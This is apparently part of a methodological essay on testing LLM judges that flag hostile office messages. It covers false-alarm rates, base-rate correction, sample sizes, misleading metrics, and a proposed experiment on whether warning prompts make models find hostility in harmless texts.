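Because both prompts are tested on the same texts, the tester should also compare the results text by text. The simplest way is to count the clean texts that the model flags under one prompt but not the other. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) describes a fuller method, mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates a prompt's effect while accounting for repeated uses of the same text.

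The evidence needs a separate score from the verdict. The tester can check that the quotations are accurate and that they include the words that make the message hostile, which the tester knows from the pairs. If the model calls the altered message hostile but quotes only "finally", the verdict counts as a hit even though the reason is wrong.

Measured error rates can also correct a total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard formula from epidemiology:

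estimated base rate = (share flagged − FA) / (H − FA)

In the archive of 10,000 messages, the first prompt flags 10.8%. If it catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the estimated share of hostile messages is (0.108 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 1%, which is correct. The manager would learn that about 100 messages are hostile, but not which ones. Small errors in the measured false alarm rate also change the estimate substantially. If the test had put that rate at 9%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and at 11% it would be below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using one set of error rates for several models can make the wrong model look better, so the tester should measure the rates separately for each model.

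### How many clean texts are enough

A model that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If its true false alarm rate is p, the chance that it passes n clean texts without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the highest rate compatible with such a result by setting this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a prompt raises no false alarms in n clean texts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate at about 3/n, unless n is very small. A prompt that raises no false alarms in 300 clean texts could therefore still have a true rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean texts with no false alarms.

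A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high. With a 70% hit rate, it would produce 99 false alarms and 70 hits in the office archive, so most of the accusations would be wrong even though the model raised no false alarms in the test. To be confident that at least half of the model's reports were correct, the tester would need about 420 clean texts without a false alarm. To be confident that at least nine in ten were correct, the tester would need about 3,800.

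Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the 300 clean texts are blunt but friendly, and the prompt flags none of them, its false alarm rate on such messages could still be about 7%.

According to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, such conclusions require roughly independent trials and test material that represents the inputs the model will receive in use. Three hundred rewordings of one thank-you note, or 300 runs on the same message, would fail both conditions.

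### Tests that make a prompt look better than it is

In many tests, at least half the cases are positive. The dog-whistle test had 50 positive and 50 negative cases, and about 69% of the film dialogues were manipulative. Such sets are good for measuring hit and false alarm rates because they contain enough cases of both kinds. But precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in an ordinary inbox, where positive cases are rarer. GPT-5.4's precision of 88% at a base rate of 50% would fall to 7% at a base rate of 1%.

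Accuracy has the opposite problem when hostile messages are rare. A program that called every message in the archive harmless would be 99% accurate but would miss all the hostile ones.

F1 leaves out the harmless messages that a model correctly passes. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 hostile messages and raises 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.90 whether the test included 20 harmless messages or 10,000, but its false alarm rate is 50% with 20 and 0.1% with 10,000.

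*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, because neither depends on the base rate. It compares two judges on 1,000 texts, of which 83 broke a rule.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 75% |

Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare how often different models break rules, and balanced accuracy suits that purpose. Someone deciding whom to accuse might prefer Judge B, which finds 16 fewer violations but makes 64 fewer false accusations. No single score is enough to make that choice, so a tester should publish both how often a judge catches violations and how often it makes false accusations.

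A test without clean texts is the least informative kind, because a model that always answers yes gets a perfect score. ErrorBench had no clean texts.

### The missing experiment

The same procedure could test whether warning models about hostility makes them find it in harmless messages. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) used a similar design. It had three open models label the same texts with a neutral system message and with one about safety, fairness and avoiding harm, and it scored misses and false alarms separately. But the safety message was general and did not warn that a text may conceal hostility, and even the neutral message for hate speech asked the model to choose a label.

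The experiment needs five conditions.

| Condition | Instruction given with the message |
| --- | --- |
| Description | "Say briefly what the writer is telling the recipient." |
| Plain question | "This message comes from an office. Is there any hostility in it?" |
| Warning | "This message may conceal hostility. Is there any hostility in it?" |
| Opposite warning | "This message may conceal good will. Is there any hostility in it?" |
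| Presupposition | "Identify the concealed hostility in this message." |

The main comparison is between the plain question and the warning, which differ only in their first sentence. The description shows what the model reports when nobody mentions hostility. The opposite warning tests whether the model follows any suggestion or only suggestions of hostility. The last condition tests the instruction that presupposes hostility.

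The experiment should use at least 500 pairs of unpublished office messages, half of them blunt. It should include several leading models as well as small ones, and each model should judge all the texts several times. The researchers should fix their predictions and decision rules in advance, as Wu and Shi did for their study of motives.

Four results are possible when the warning replaces the plain question.

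| Clean texts flagged | Hostile texts flagged | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More | More, with d' unchanged | The warning lowers the criterion |
| More | No more | The warning makes judgement worse |
| No more | More | The warning makes judgement better |
| No more | No more | The warning has no effect |

Either of the first two results would support the claim, and either of the last two would count against it for that model. Judgement could plausibly improve, because the models that Wu and Shi tested attributed less malice than people did until the text contained a reason to suspect it.

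The warning might also cause false alarms by suggesting that hostility is common. To test this, the researchers could repeat the comparison, telling the model in both conditions that 1% of the messages are hostile. If the warning still added false alarms, the model's estimate of how common hostility is would probably not be the cause.

Refuting the claim takes more texts than supporting it. Suppose the model gives different verdicts with the two prompts on 5% of the clean texts. With 500 clean texts, the researchers would have about an 85% chance of detecting a rise of three percentage points in false alarms. They would need about 1,900 clean texts to rule out a rise of even one point, which would mean 99 more false alarms in the office archive.
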